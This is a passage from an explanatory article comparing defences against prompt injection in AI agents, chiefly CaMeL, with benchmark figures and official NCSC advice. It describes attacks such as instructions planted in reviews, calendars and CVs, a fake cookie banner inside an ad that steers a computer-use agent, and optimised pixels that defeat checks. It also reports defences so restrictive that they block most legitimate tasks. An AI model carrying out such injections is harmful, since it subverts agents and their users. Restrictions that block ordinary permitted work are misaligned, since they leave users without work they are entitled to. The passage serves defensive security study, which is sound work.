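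Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the CaMeL paper, ran a newer test on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. They tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent used it. The rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another in the way described above, and adding the separate channel stopped them.

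The token figures don't include the user's time. How often CaMeL asks for confirmation depends on its policies, and strict ones interfere with a lot of legitimate work. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halved the share of tasks CaMeL completed. Asking the user to approve each blocked action would recover some of these tasks, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

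Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies, which is partly why two other studies left it out of some of their tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites the extensive policies CaMeL would need for each set of tasks, and *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) concluded that CaMeL's interpreter and policies couldn't be transferred to one benchmark without replacing the core of the defence.

### False answers and wrong clicks

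Even when the plan is fixed, its results can be false. If the user asks for a summary of customer reviews, an instruction planted in a review can still make the model that reads them write a false summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can change the entire content of the email, though not its recipient.

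Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are harder to protect, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had this model plan in advance for likely situations, such as a cookie banner appearing or a click failing. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

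The researchers, two of whom also worked on CaMeL, report that the design keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. A user would also need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

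An attacker can still exploit the branches in such a plan. In one test, researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan called for closing any cookie banner, so when the reading model supplied the position of the fake one, the agent followed its plan exactly and clicked through to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because "click at this position" has no fixed meaning, unlike "send this file to this address".

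Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks. One compared the screenshot with the page's code, which stopped the attack when the advertisement was simple but not when it was more elaborate. The other asked a second model to confirm what the first had found. An advertisement with optimised pixels, a form of adversarial example, got past both.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

A request such as "Read Daniel's email and do what he asks" is a more basic problem for CaMeL, because the right sequence of tool calls depends on text that the planning model must not read. A plan can cover a few likely requests, but not everything Daniel might ask.

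*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. It introduces 60 tasks that all do. These tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The results in the table are for GPT-4o, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is a separate model.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
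|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks proposed changes to it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | Restricts tools with rules for each task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan as a program | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the three other models in the main comparison, so any security it provided there was of no practical use. The set-up may partly explain why the score was exactly zero, because CaMeL needs policies and detailed descriptions of tool outputs for each new environment. Still, Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed plan, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks had the same cause.

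Microsoft's FIDES instead has the agent plan one step at a time, with untrusted results hidden from the planning model. In Foerster and colleagues' computer tests, however, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. FIDES also can't carry out a request like Daniel's, because the planning model would have to read the email to know what to do.

### Simpler patterns

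Many products don't need a general-purpose assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's developers, describe six designs for narrower agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
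| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner refers to untrusted values by name without reading them | Change the values |
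| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the removal, such as a database search |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests using map-reduce or two models to screen CVs. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each CV and might return only a score. An instruction hidden in one CV then can't change another candidate's score or make the system send an email. It may still raise that candidate's own score, which was the purpose of the attack in David C's example, so a recruiter would still need to read the CVs that the system recommends.

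David C recommends an even simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could do. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because a stranger has no access to the employee's files.

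The rule resembles Biba's integrity model, an older security principle under which a program that reads less trustworthy data can no longer perform more trusted actions. The rule is easy to explain and needs no interpreter. But it applies to the AI model as a whole, so an assistant that reads one outside email loses access to everything the sender couldn't reach. The employee couldn't use it to compare a customer's email with the company's own files. CaMeL tracks individual values, so it can allow the comparison and restrict only where the result goes.

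### Official advice

David C's NCSC post advises developers to assume that an attacker can control any tool the model can use. On that assumption, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He therefore prioritises deterministic safeguards on the system's actions over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, and cites CaMeL and the six patterns as ways to build those safeguards. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

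Monitoring supplements these limits. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can provide an early warning. A design like CaMeL should produce useful logs, because the interpreter can record which action it blocked and where the suspicious value came from.

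David C aligned these steps with ETSI TS 104 223, a standard from the European body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The advice to limit actions is therefore part of a general security framework that also covers design, staff awareness and monitoring.

### Limits outside the model, or better models?

Supporters of designs like CaMeL argue that the model itself cannot provide a security guarantee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was the first exception.

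One argument against these limits is that they remove much of what makes an agent useful while models are becoming harder to attack. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, none of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and only 1.5 percent worked on Claude Fable 5. CaMeL lowered the two models' completion rate on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 13.4 percentage points. On those figures, a company that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would complete noticeably fewer tasks in order to block attacks that were already failing.

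Nobody adapted the attacks to GPT-5.5, so its zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading it as general resistance. MetaSecAlign, the most useful defence in the AgentDyn table, also looked secure on AgentDojo until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it.

Narisetty and colleagues also criticise the restrictive designs because developers have mostly tested them on fixed lists of attacks. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time. The test used one attack template and a weak model, so this result is only a first indication. CaMeL's guarantee against added steps follows from its structure and doesn't depend on adaptive testing, but its policies, its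 tags and the code that enforces them do need to be tested this way.

Better models may also lose less performance under the restrictions, because they write more complete plans. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points, compared with an average of 21.6 for all five. A company can run a resistant model inside a restrictive design, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

Trading usefulness for security is harder in open-ended work. A bank might accept an agent that completes half as many transfers if staff handle the rest, but a shopper whose assistant stops at every unexpected login page would probably turn the protection off.
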